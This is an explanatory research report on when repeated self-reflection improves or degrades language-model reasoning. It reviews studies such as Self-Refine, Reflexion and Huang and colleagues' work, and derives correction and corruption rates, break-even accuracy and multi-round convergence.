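# When repeated self-reflection makes AI reasoning worse

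## How AI models reflect on their own answers

In self-reflection, an AI model examines an answer it has written, or is still writing, and revises it. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users ask them to check their work, developers build the request into software, and AI companies train them to check themselves at length before they reply. This often improves answers. But a model can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, use a lot of computation on an answer that was right at the start, or repeat the same reasoning without making progress. This report is about what makes repeated self-reflection helpful or harmful.

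### Writing one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 runs, and each run can use the text that earlier runs produced. The software never removes tokens, so the model can correct a mistaken step only by adding more text.

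Most of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps a single run can carry out when each step depends on the one before. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit with a puzzle in which the model reads a series of rearrangements of five objects and gives the net result, which is one of 60 possibilities. Small transformers that learned to write down the running result after every rearrangement solved the puzzle at every length tried, up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers erased those written steps, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Models that had learned to answer without writing steps solved short inputs but failed when the input was too long for their number of layers.

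Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from the finding that a standard transformer answering at once cannot solve some surprisingly simple problems, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected. They prove that writing intermediate tokens extends the range of problems it can solve, by an amount that depends on how many tokens it writes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows more exactly that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size T can solve.

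A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. When He and colleagues erased the traces of openly available models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the American competition AIME. Shuffling the sentences of a trace did not lower accuracy, because the model could still find the answer in the text, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing them. The paper also includes a proof that the final step, from finished trace to answer, cannot add a long chain of reasoning of its own. If a problem needs such a chain and the trace goes wrong, the model therefore has little means of recovering.

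However, a trace need not be an accurate record of the model's computation. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that transformers can learn to use rows of meaningless dots in place of written steps, and that the dots improve their performance on certain problems whose parts can be worked on in parallel. The dots give the model more room for this work but carry no intermediate results forward, so the finding is compatible with the shuffle experiment. The words "let me check" in a trace are therefore only weak evidence that the model checked anything.

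### Three kinds of loop

A person or a program can prompt a model to revise its own answers. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to do this without extra training. The model writes a draft, is asked for specific feedback on it, and is then asked to use that feedback to write a better version. Each pass from an earlier answer to a new one is a revision round. In one example, the task is to write a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N. The model's first program adds them one at a time. In its feedback, the model says this is slow and recommends the formula N(N+1)/2, which it uses in the second program. Each later prompt also includes all the earlier drafts and feedback to help the model avoid repeating its mistakes. The process ends after a set number of rounds, at most four in these experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal to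 stop.

A model can also reflect unprompted within a single reasoning trace. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) includes an example from a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek was then training. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again from the original equation. Because it reconsiders before giving an answer, there is no separate first answer and revision to compare. To find out what the model would have answered before the "Wait", a researcher has to cut the trace at that point and make the model answer immediately.

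The remaining kind of loop involves an agent, a model connected to something it can act on, such as a web browser or a computer's command line. The agent acts, observes the result and tries again. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) put an agent into a simulated household described in text and gave it the task of examining a mug with a desk lamp. On the first attempt, it searched the drawers, found a mug on desk 1, went to desk 2 and tried twice to switch on a lamp there. Nothing happened, and the attempt failed. The model then wrote itself a note that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug and that the lamp was on desk 1. The software kept this note for the second attempt, in which the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug, used the lamp and succeeded. It still picked up the mug first, so the general lesson in the note seems to have helped less than the lamp's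 location, which the agent had learned from the room.

Real systems mix these loops. For example, Anthropic's documentation page *Steering thinking* explains that Claude can reason between actions and assess each result before choosing what to do next.

### Where the feedback comes from

The mug example suggests that any of the three loops can run with or without external feedback, which is information from outside the model about whether an answer works, such as a test result, an error message or a proof checker's verdict. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only the question and its own output. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates external feedback with an agent that has to fix a reported bug. The agent changes the program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises the change. If it only reread its own code and judged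 whether it was correct, the loop would be intrinsic.

*Self-Refine*, an early study, had models revise their answers based almost entirely on their own feedback. Across seven tasks, this raised the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 percentage points on average. The gains were largest where quality is a matter of preference. In a dialogue task, judges preferred GPT-4's revised replies to its first replies 74.6% of the time. On mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 gained nothing and the other two models gained 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback, because ChatGPT responded "everything looks good" to 94% of its own solutions. Only 74.8% of its first answers were right, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to 5 points or more.

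*Reflexion* was designed to use external feedback. For programming tasks, the model wrote up to six small tests, ran its program against them and, if a test failed, wrote a reflection before trying again. With GPT-4, this method solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. The feedback came from running the code, but it was only as reliable as the tests the model had written. On another set of exercises, MBPP, the method did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone (77.1% against 80.1%). Of the programs that passed all of the model's own tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

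Shinn and colleagues also took their method apart, on 50 hard exercises in the programming language Rust:

| What GPT-4 had | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no loop | 60% |
| Tests, but no written reflection | 60% |
| Written reflection, but no tests | 52% |
| Both | 68% |

Reflection without tests scored eight points lower than no loop at all. According to the researchers, the model could not tell when a program already worked, so it kept editing and broke it. The gap amounts to four exercises, which is thin evidence on its own, but larger studies later measured the same kind of loss.

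Another of their experiments is weaker evidence than it appears. On questions about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4 was given the relevant passages and improved from 68% to 80% across repeated attempts. But the researchers graded each answer against the reference answer, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Someone who asks a chatbot a new question has no reference answer to check the response against.

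Tayal and colleagues describe the weakness of intrinsic self-correction as circularity. If a model has the same blind spots when it checks an answer as when it wrote it, it will miss the same errors. When an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, rereading the answer cannot fill that gap. External feedback can also fail, because the model may receive an accurate error message but attribute the error to the wrong part of the program.

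### Training models to reason at length

*Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* raised the hope that a model could improve its answers without further training, just by being asked to review them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) then introduced o1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers and that, according to OpenAI, "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" through training. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose with more computation during training and with more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering.

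Longer reasoning is one way to use test-time compute. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines this compute as a budget that can vary while the trained model stays fixed. The budget may consist of reasoning steps, rounds of checking, separate attempts or uses of a tool. OpenAI's o1 results involve both longer reasoning and repeated attempts. The company's earlier model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Any claim that reflection is valuable therefore needs to compare it with making several fresh attempts.

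Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek then described how they trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They rewarded the model for reaching the correct final answer in the required format and placed no constraint on how it reasoned. During training, its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew steadily longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. Nobody had taught the model to reflect, so it evidently learned to do so because reflection helped it reach correct answers. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from reflection, because trace length and other reasoning habits grew along with accuracy. Rewarding only correct answers also does nothing to discourage long traces.

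Companies now offer an effort setting that lets users roughly control how much a model reasons. Anthropic's has five levels, from "low" to "max", and OpenAI offers a similar scale that starts at "none" on some models. Anthropic's guide, *Effort*, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes Google's levels as relative guidelines. At a given setting, Claude still reasons longer about a hard problem than an easy one, and may answer a simple question without a reasoning trace. A separate limit on total tokens does cut the model off.

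The companies' own advice suggests that more reasoning is not always worthwhile. For its model Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at "high", the middle of the five effort levels, which already provides most of the gain in capability. Above that level, the gains vary by task, and "max" costs more than the level below it, often for little improvement.

Users of these commercial models seldom see the raw reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's raw traces and showed a summary written by the model, and Google also provides summaries. Anthropic charges for every token of the full trace, however much of it the user sees. Experiments that cut, erase or rewrite a trace need access to the original, so many of them use open models such as DeepSeek-R1.

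### Three senses of "worse"

When people say that reflection made answers worse, they may mean that it lowered accuracy, so the model answers fewer questions correctly after the loop than before it. For example, reflection without tests lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the Rust exercises from 60% to 52%. To detect such a drop, a researcher needs the correct answers and a record of what the model would have answered without the loop.

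"Worse" may also mean wasted computation, where the answer stays the same but the user waits longer and pays more for it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the finished DeepSeek-R1 model still reasons more than it needs to on simple questions. Accuracy scores don't measure this harm, so a comparison also has to count tokens. The waste may matter little to someone who wants a correct answer and is in no hurry.

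Saying that self-reflection makes reasoning worse can also mean that the model holds a wrong answer more firmly. When ChatGPT approved its own faulty mathematics, the answers stayed wrong but gained an assurance that they had passed a check. Tayal and colleagues note a longer-lasting form in agents that store their reflections, where one poor lesson can carry its mistake into later tasks. Repeated attempts can have the same problem. Among the known failures of majority voting, Niu and colleagues list attempts that share an error and so produce a confident majority for the wrong answer. Counting right and wrong answers misses this harm, since the answer is wrong both before and after reflection. Researchers have to measure instead how confident the model has become, or how much evidence it now takes to change the answer.

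## Revising an answer: corrections, new mistakes and the break-even point

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, and later studies of revision often start from it.

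### Revising without the answer key

As in *Self-Refine*, each model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer and then answered again. Each model had up to two rounds of feedback and revision. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K problems and all 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, while the other models answered 200 from each.

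In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent guests and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave $18. On review, it found the mistake and corrected the answer to $24. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt cost $75, but then changed this to a wrong answer.

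Huang and colleagues first copied the procedure of earlier studies, in which a program compares each answer with the correct one and ends the loop as soon as they match. Scores rose from 75.8% to 89.7% for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, and from 95.5% to 97.5% for GPT-4 on GSM8K. But like the *Reflexion* experiment on Wikipedia articles, this procedure cannot lower a score. On a multiple-choice test, even random guessing would raise the score if the model guessed only where its first answer was wrong.

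The researchers then took the answer key away and let the models decide whether to keep their answers:

| Model and test | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
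| Llama-2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

A fourth model, GPT-4-Turbo, lost 1.5 points on GSM8K and 1 point on CommonSenseQA over the two rounds. All four models therefore scored lower on both tests than they had with their first answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after the first round and 178 after the second.

The wording of the request explains some of the damage. GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look plausible, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the instruction pushed the model towards one of them. They tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its score dropped by only half a point on each test. The same request still lowered Llama-2's score on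 GSM8K from 62% to 41.5%. None of the wordings improved the scores, and the researchers concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

### Two rates instead of one score

GPT-4's fall from 191 to 183 correct answers is a net change. The first round may have spoilt eight right answers and repaired none, or spoilt 17 and repaired all nine that were wrong. Reitich (2026) uses this case in *Correction and Corruption* to argue that researchers should record each question's result before and after a revision, and report two rates. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that the round makes right. The corruption rate, γ (gamma), is the share of initially right answers that the round makes wrong.

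These two rates and the starting accuracy determine the outcome exactly. Let p₀ be the accuracy before the round and p₁ the accuracy after it. Wrong answers make up 1 − p₀ of the total, and the round corrects a share c of them, so it gains (1 − p₀)c. Right answers make up p₀, and the round corrupts a share γ of them, so it loses p₀γ. The change in accuracy is therefore

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

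This is bookkeeping and holds for any set of questions on which someone has measured the rates. The round raises accuracy when the gain is larger than the loss, which means

c/γ > p₀/(1 − p₀)

Revision raises accuracy only if the correction rate (the share of wrong answers the model fixes), divided by the corruption rate (the share of right answers it makes wrong), is greater than the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 75% accuracy that ratio is 3, so the correction rate has to be more than three times the corruption rate. At 95% it is 19, so a model that corrupts more than one in 19 of its right answers, about 5.3%, loses accuracy even if it corrects every mistake.

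Solving the same condition for p₀ gives the break-even point, c/(c + γ). The round raises a model's accuracy if it starts below this point and lowers it if it starts above.

A strong model therefore has more to lose from the same behaviour. GPT-4 spoilt at least eight of its 191 right answers, or 4.2%. To make up for that, it would have had to repair eight of its nine wrong ones. A model with 150 right answers out of 200 that spoilt the same share would lose about six, and it could make up for them by repairing any six of its 50 wrong answers. GPT-4's correction rate can't be calculated from the published totals, but Reitich infers a little more from the run with the answer key. In that run, the score rose from 191 to 195 and the procedure left right answers alone, so GPT-4 must have repaired exactly four. If it also repaired four without the key, it spoilt 12.

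Strong models may also find it harder to correct their mistakes, because the ones they still make are difficult. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports a correction rate of 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 16.7% for a stronger DeepSeek model. But a strong model may also change fewer correct answers to wrong ones, so starting accuracy alone does not predict whether a revision will help.

The two rates also depend on what the model is given when it revises. In one of Reitich's experiments, a small model, Llama 3.2, solved 83.8% of 500 arithmetic problems on its own. Reitich then had it solve them again after giving it a weaker Mistral model's worked solutions. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but corrupted 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy dropped to 67.4%. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and corrupted 10 of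 its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary self-revision, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own Python programs, all of which already passed their tests, and broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained material that Mistral had written about the task, it broke 100. This shows that adding material to a revision prompt can make a model break more working programs. The extra material might have helped with programs that failed, but the experiment didn't include any.

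### What happens over many rounds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out where repeated revision leads if c and γ stay the same in every round. After a round, the right answers are the ones that were right and survived, plus the ones that were wrong and got corrected:

p₁ = (1 − γ)p₀ + c(1 − p₀)

Accuracy stops changing when corrections and corruptions balance, which happens at the break-even point. Write b for this point, c/(c + γ). Subtracting b from both sides of the equation and simplifying gives

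p₁ − b = (1 − c − γ)(p₀ − b)

Each round multiplies the distance from the break-even point by 1 − c − γ. This factor is between 0 and 1 as long as a model is more likely to finish with a right answer when it starts from a right answer than from a wrong one, which Yang and colleagues found holds in practice. After t rounds, the distance is (1 − c − γ)ᵗ times its initial value.

Take an illustrative model that corrects 20% of its wrong answers in each round and corrupts 3% of its right ones. Its break-even point is 0.20/0.23, or 0.87, and the distance shrinks by a factor of 0.77 each round. Suppose it starts with 950 right answers out of 1,000. The first round repairs 10 of the 50 wrong answers and spoils about 28 of the right ones. If it starts with 600 right answers, the first round repairs 80 and spoils 18. The accuracy then develops like this:

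| Round | Start at 0.95 | Start at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Accuracy in both columns approaches 0.87. The same loop, with the same rates of correction and new mistakes, lowers accuracy for one set of answers and raises it for the other, and with enough rounds the advantage of a higher starting accuracy disappears. Individual answers keep changing even after accuracy levels off. At 0.87, each further round still corrects about 26 answers in 1,000 and makes about 26 others wrong, so a user who stops after round 20 may get a different answer from one who stops after round 21.

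Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, which fits most of the cases they plot, where accuracy rises towards it. For a model that starts above the limit, it is a lower bound. They observed this with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K problems. Asking "Are you sure?" made the model give up correct answers more readily, which lowered the limit below its starting accuracy, and its accuracy then fell towards the limit round by round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar decline in models that judge in each round whether their answer needs revision. Over several rounds, these models introduced more errors than they corrected.

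If a model never changed a right answer to a wrong one, γ would be 0 and the limit would be 100%, however low the correction rate. Yang and colleagues simulated this by stopping the loop at the first correct answer, and accuracy climbed towards 100%. This is the answer-key procedure that Huang and colleagues criticised, and the formula explains why it made revision look so effective.

### Do the rates stay the same?

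To test the theory, Yang and colleagues measured c and γ in a single round, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and compared the predictions with the actual results. They used eight models and eight sets of questions but did not test every combination. The predicted and actual curves were close, and for Llama 3 8B the two rates stayed nearly constant from round to round.

In another check, the researchers replaced the first answers to set the starting accuracy at 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The final accuracy was the same each time. This is weaker evidence for constant rates than it seems. If every question has its own correction and corruption rates, each question's accuracy approaches its own limit regardless of where it starts, so the average also approaches a fixed limit. The result would look the same even if the rates for the whole set changed from round to round.

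The share of wrong answers that a model corrects will probably fall from round to round. Suppose half of its wrong answers are slips, and it corrects half of the remaining slips in each round. The other half come from gaps in its knowledge, and it never corrects those. In the first round it corrects 25% of its wrong answers. Slips then make up a smaller share of the wrong answers that remain, so it corrects only 17% of them in the second round and 10% in the third. A forecast based on the first round would therefore overestimate later corrections.

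Reitich used arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity to test how much the rates vary between questions. Rates measured on a mixture of all levels predicted accuracy on a new, similar mixture to within about 0.8 percentage points on average. When the same rates were applied to questions from a single level, the average error was 7.1 points. Measuring separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. Errors of this size are likely when c and γ are measured on one set of questions and applied to a harder or easier set.

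Reitich looked for visible features of GSM8K problems that would show when a second look helps. Llama 3.2 wrote two answers to each problem, and another model chose between them. This raised accuracy on problems of up to five sentences but lowered it by about two points on longer ones. However, the longer group contained only 134 problems, and Reitich picked sentence count after trying six features, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

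The calculation for repeated rounds also assumes that an answer's history does not matter, so a right answer that has just replaced a wrong one is as likely to stay right in the next round as one that was right all along. Reitich tested this on a sequence of two different steps. Mistral answered after seeing Llama's solution, then a third model checked the answer and could replace it. Combining the rates measured separately for each step gave roughly the right result on average, but for one group of problems a predicted probability was off by 13 percentage points. The assumption is more plausible in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where the model saw only its latest answer, than in *Self-Refine* or an ordinary chat, where it also sees all the earlier versions.

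The formula for a single round is exact, but the formula for many rounds is an approximation that has worked well over about five rounds on fairly uniform sets of questions.

### Problems whose answers are easy to check

Huang and colleagues used models from 2023 and two kinds of question. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) ran one round of revision on five newer models, choosing tasks where they thought a second look might be useful. Revision helped most clearly on satisfiability (SAT) problems. Each problem has many short logical clauses about true-or-false variables, and the model has to find values that make every clause true. Finding them can take a long search, but checking a proposed solution only means going through the clauses.

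All five models improved on SAT. Mistral Large rose from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On average, the round removed about two-thirds of the errors. Results were mixed on the multiple-choice questions of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two models gained between 4 and 6 points, Gemini 3 Pro gained 1, and Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about a point or less.

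Stav and colleagues report how many answers moved in each direction, so one can calculate the rates. For Mistral on SAT, 32.5% of all answers went from wrong to right and 32.9% stayed wrong, which makes c = 32.5/65.4, or 50%. Another 2.1% went from right to wrong and 32.5% stayed right, so γ = 2.1/34.6, or 6%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the BBEH multiple-choice questions, the same calculation gives c = 12.75/65, or 20%, and γ = 13.25/35, or 38%. These two cases started from almost the same accuracy, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge:

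| Model and test | Before | After | c | γ | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |

Claude's score moved by half a point, or two questions out of 400, yet 26% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This is a large effect for someone who needs a particular answer, but it isn't visible in the accuracy score.

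On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude's accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5% after revision, even though it changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. So few answers were right at the start that correcting a small share of the wrong ones outweighed the losses. Some of the original right answers were probably lucky guesses, and Claude may have done little more than guess again when it revised.

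To find out what makes a task suitable for revision, Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate each of BBEH's 23 kinds of task for how much reasoning it needs and how easy its answers are to check. Gains tended to be larger on tasks with higher ratings, with correlations of 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of checking. Averaged over the five models, revision raised scores by 16 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house. It lowered scores by 4 points on film recommendations, where there is no procedure for checking an answer. The ratings are rough, since they come from language models and describe whole categories of task.

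Revision can also make answers worse on tasks with no single correct answer. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue on 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models kept their first clue more often, and their scores rose.

### Preventing losses and producing gains

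The SAT results leave open whether a prompt can make a model as careful with other kinds of answer. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), Liu and Meng studied repeated revision in seven models on GSM8K, MATH (a harder set of mathematics problems) and StrategyQA (whose questions require several steps of everyday reasoning). They independently arrived at Reitich's condition for a gain.

Only three models avoided a loss in accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini did not change. The rest, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, became less accurate. (The paper's abstract mentions seven models, but its count of gains and losses comes to eight.) OpenAI trained o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 to reason before answering, so such training evidently does not guarantee that a model will keep its correct answers.

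The models that avoided a loss all had corruption rates below 0.5%. Such a low threshold makes sense for tasks that models already do well. A model that starts at 95% accuracy and corrects a tenth of its mistakes breaks even at a corruption rate of 0.53%. The threshold is much higher for harder tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained slightly on Humanity's Last Exam while corrupting 27% of its right answers.

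Liu and Meng then changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer first. GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate dropped from 2% to 0%, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A corruption rate of 2% can lower the score by at most 2 points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The new prompt made almost no difference to models that already corrupted very few answers. Because the researchers changed only the prompt, this is better evidence that corruption lowered the score than a comparison between models would be.

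The gain was only 0.2 points because the prompt stopped GPT-4o-mini from spoiling right answers but did not make it much better at correcting wrong ones. Liu and Meng think a higher correction rate probably requires further training. If so, a careful prompt can at most make revision harmless on such tasks, and the user still pays for the extra rounds.

### Why the studies disagree

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, reached more favourable conclusions. It introduced a test called CorrectBench and used it to compare 11 correction methods on seven sets of questions. *Self-Refine* improved the average results of several models on all six sets where it was tested. It added 5 points on GSM8K, 7 on MATH and 22 on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Models trained to reason at length gained little from any method.

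Part of the disagreement with Huang and colleagues disappears when we compare results for the same method. They took their mathematics and common-sense prompts from a method called RCI. In CorrectBench, RCI added only half a point on GSM8K and lost 3.7 points on CommonSenseQA. *Reflexion* lost 19 points on GSM8K without its external tools but gained 3 with them. "Self-correction" therefore covers procedures with very different correction and corruption rates, and an average over all of them is a poor guide to any one.

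The quality of the first answer matters just as much. Huang and colleagues showed this with a task from *Self-Refine* in which the model writes a text containing 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt did not clearly require all of the words, but the feedback step had the model identify the missing ones. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of words used from 53% to 61%. After they added the requirement to the first prompt, the first draft used 82% of the words and revision lowered this to 75%, which showed that the earlier gain had come from giving the model an instruction missing from the first prompt.

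CorrectBench's results call for similar caution. Simply asking the models to reason step by step, with no revision, brought them to 92.0% on GSM8K, slightly above the 91.7% they reached with *Self-Refine*. This does not explain the jump on GPQA, where step-by-step reasoning lowered the score. But the models' first answers on GPQA were right only 19% of the time, and blind guessing would score about 25%, since the questions normally have four options. This suggests that something other than reasoning, perhaps the format of the answers, lowered the first score, and revision may have fixed some of that. The sets were also small, at roughly 100 questions each, so a difference of a few points for any single model could be chance.

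*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the earlier literature, found no study in which self-feedback from prompting alone improved a model's answers on tasks in general. The exceptions were tasks with unusual advantages, such as those whose answers a model can break into parts and check separately. SAT is an extreme case, so the success Stav and colleagues report on it fits the survey's conclusion, though their gains on other tasks go somewhat beyond it.

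Even in these results, some of the improvement may come from extra written reasoning that the model could have done before giving its first answer. Stav and colleagues kept new facts about the problem out of the revision prompt, but the prompts also differed in how much reasoning they asked for. On BBEH's open-ended questions, the first prompt told the model that it was "a precise short-answer engine", while the later prompts asked for a critique and a new solution with reasoning. On SAT, only the second prompt told the model to verify each clause step by step. One could separate the effect of this reasoning from that of revision by adding the same instruction to the first prompt and seeing how many errors were left for a revision to correct.

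## Why models misjudge and entrench their own errors

To correct a wrong answer deliberately, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the faulty step and repair it. The correction rate measures these three abilities together, so it can't show which of them is missing when revision fails.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) measured how well models find mistakes separately from how well they correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 model had written for five kinds of puzzle. Human annotators marked the first mistake in solutions to four of the kinds, and a program did most of this for the fifth. The annotators had no special expertise, but they agreed almost perfectly. The five models tested did much worse. The best, GPT-4, located the mistake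 exactly, or correctly reported that there was none, in 53% of the solutions. Having a model judge every step separately also made it report mistakes more often in solutions that had none.

The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was. Their software removed the faulty step and everything after it, had the model write a different step, and let it continue from there. Depending on the puzzle, this repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and spoilt 0% to 11% of the right ones. Going back to a randomly chosen step repaired only 5% to 22% and spoilt 7% to 16%. Tyen and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was finding mistakes. The losses are rough estimates, since each kind of puzzle had only 45 to 88 right answers, but they matter for strong models. On puzzles about tracking objects that people swap, the rates imply that a model already answering more than about 87% correctly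 would become less accurate, even when told where its mistakes are.

These models were from 2023, but later ones also had difficulty locating errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution even when also given a correct one.

Li also tested whether models notice that an answer is wrong. The experiment used three older models and their wrong answers to 500 school mathematics problems:

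| Model | Wrong answers | Noticed | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |

Claude detected the fewest errors but corrected the largest share. A model can correct an error without identifying it, by solving the problem again and getting a different answer. Three models are too few to establish a general relationship between detection and correction. Li also measured detection only on wrong answers, so a model that labeled every solution wrong would score 100%. GPT-3.5's high score may partly reflect a tendency to label solutions wrong.

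The hints, which named the step where the error supposedly was, lowered the repair rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude by about half. DeepSeek went from 5 repairs to 8 out of 30, which could be chance, although the paper's abstract says that hints hurt all three models. The result doesn't contradict Tyen and colleagues, because Li's hints were the models' own guesses, and a wrong guess sends the model to the wrong step. Li also left the faulty solution in the prompt, while Tyen and colleagues deleted it from the first mistake onwards.

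### The blind spot for self-written errors

Models are much better at correcting an error in someone else's text than in their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) showed this by placing identical errors in the user's message and in the model's own reply. In one example, a user asks what 1 + 1 is. When Tsui started the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and let the model continue, it added nothing, but when the same wrong answer was part of the user's message, the model replied that it was incorrect.

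Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of two success rates: how often the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own text, divided by how often it does so when the error is in the user's. If a model recovers from 30% of the errors in its own text and 90% of those in the user's, its blind spot is 67%. Across 14 open models that were not using long reasoning, the average was 64.5%. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. The models reached the right answer this often:

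| Type of problem | Error in own text | Error in user's text | Error in own text, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 20% | 62% | 50% |

The models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed but didn't use it. Tsui attributes this to their training examples, which mostly show answers without mistakes. In ordinary training datasets, at most about a tenth of the answers contained a sentence starting with a word like "Wait" or "However". In one large collection of reasoning traces, the typical answer contained 170 such sentences. Models trained to reason at length had small blind spots or none. Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of the errors without a reasoning trace and 84% with one.

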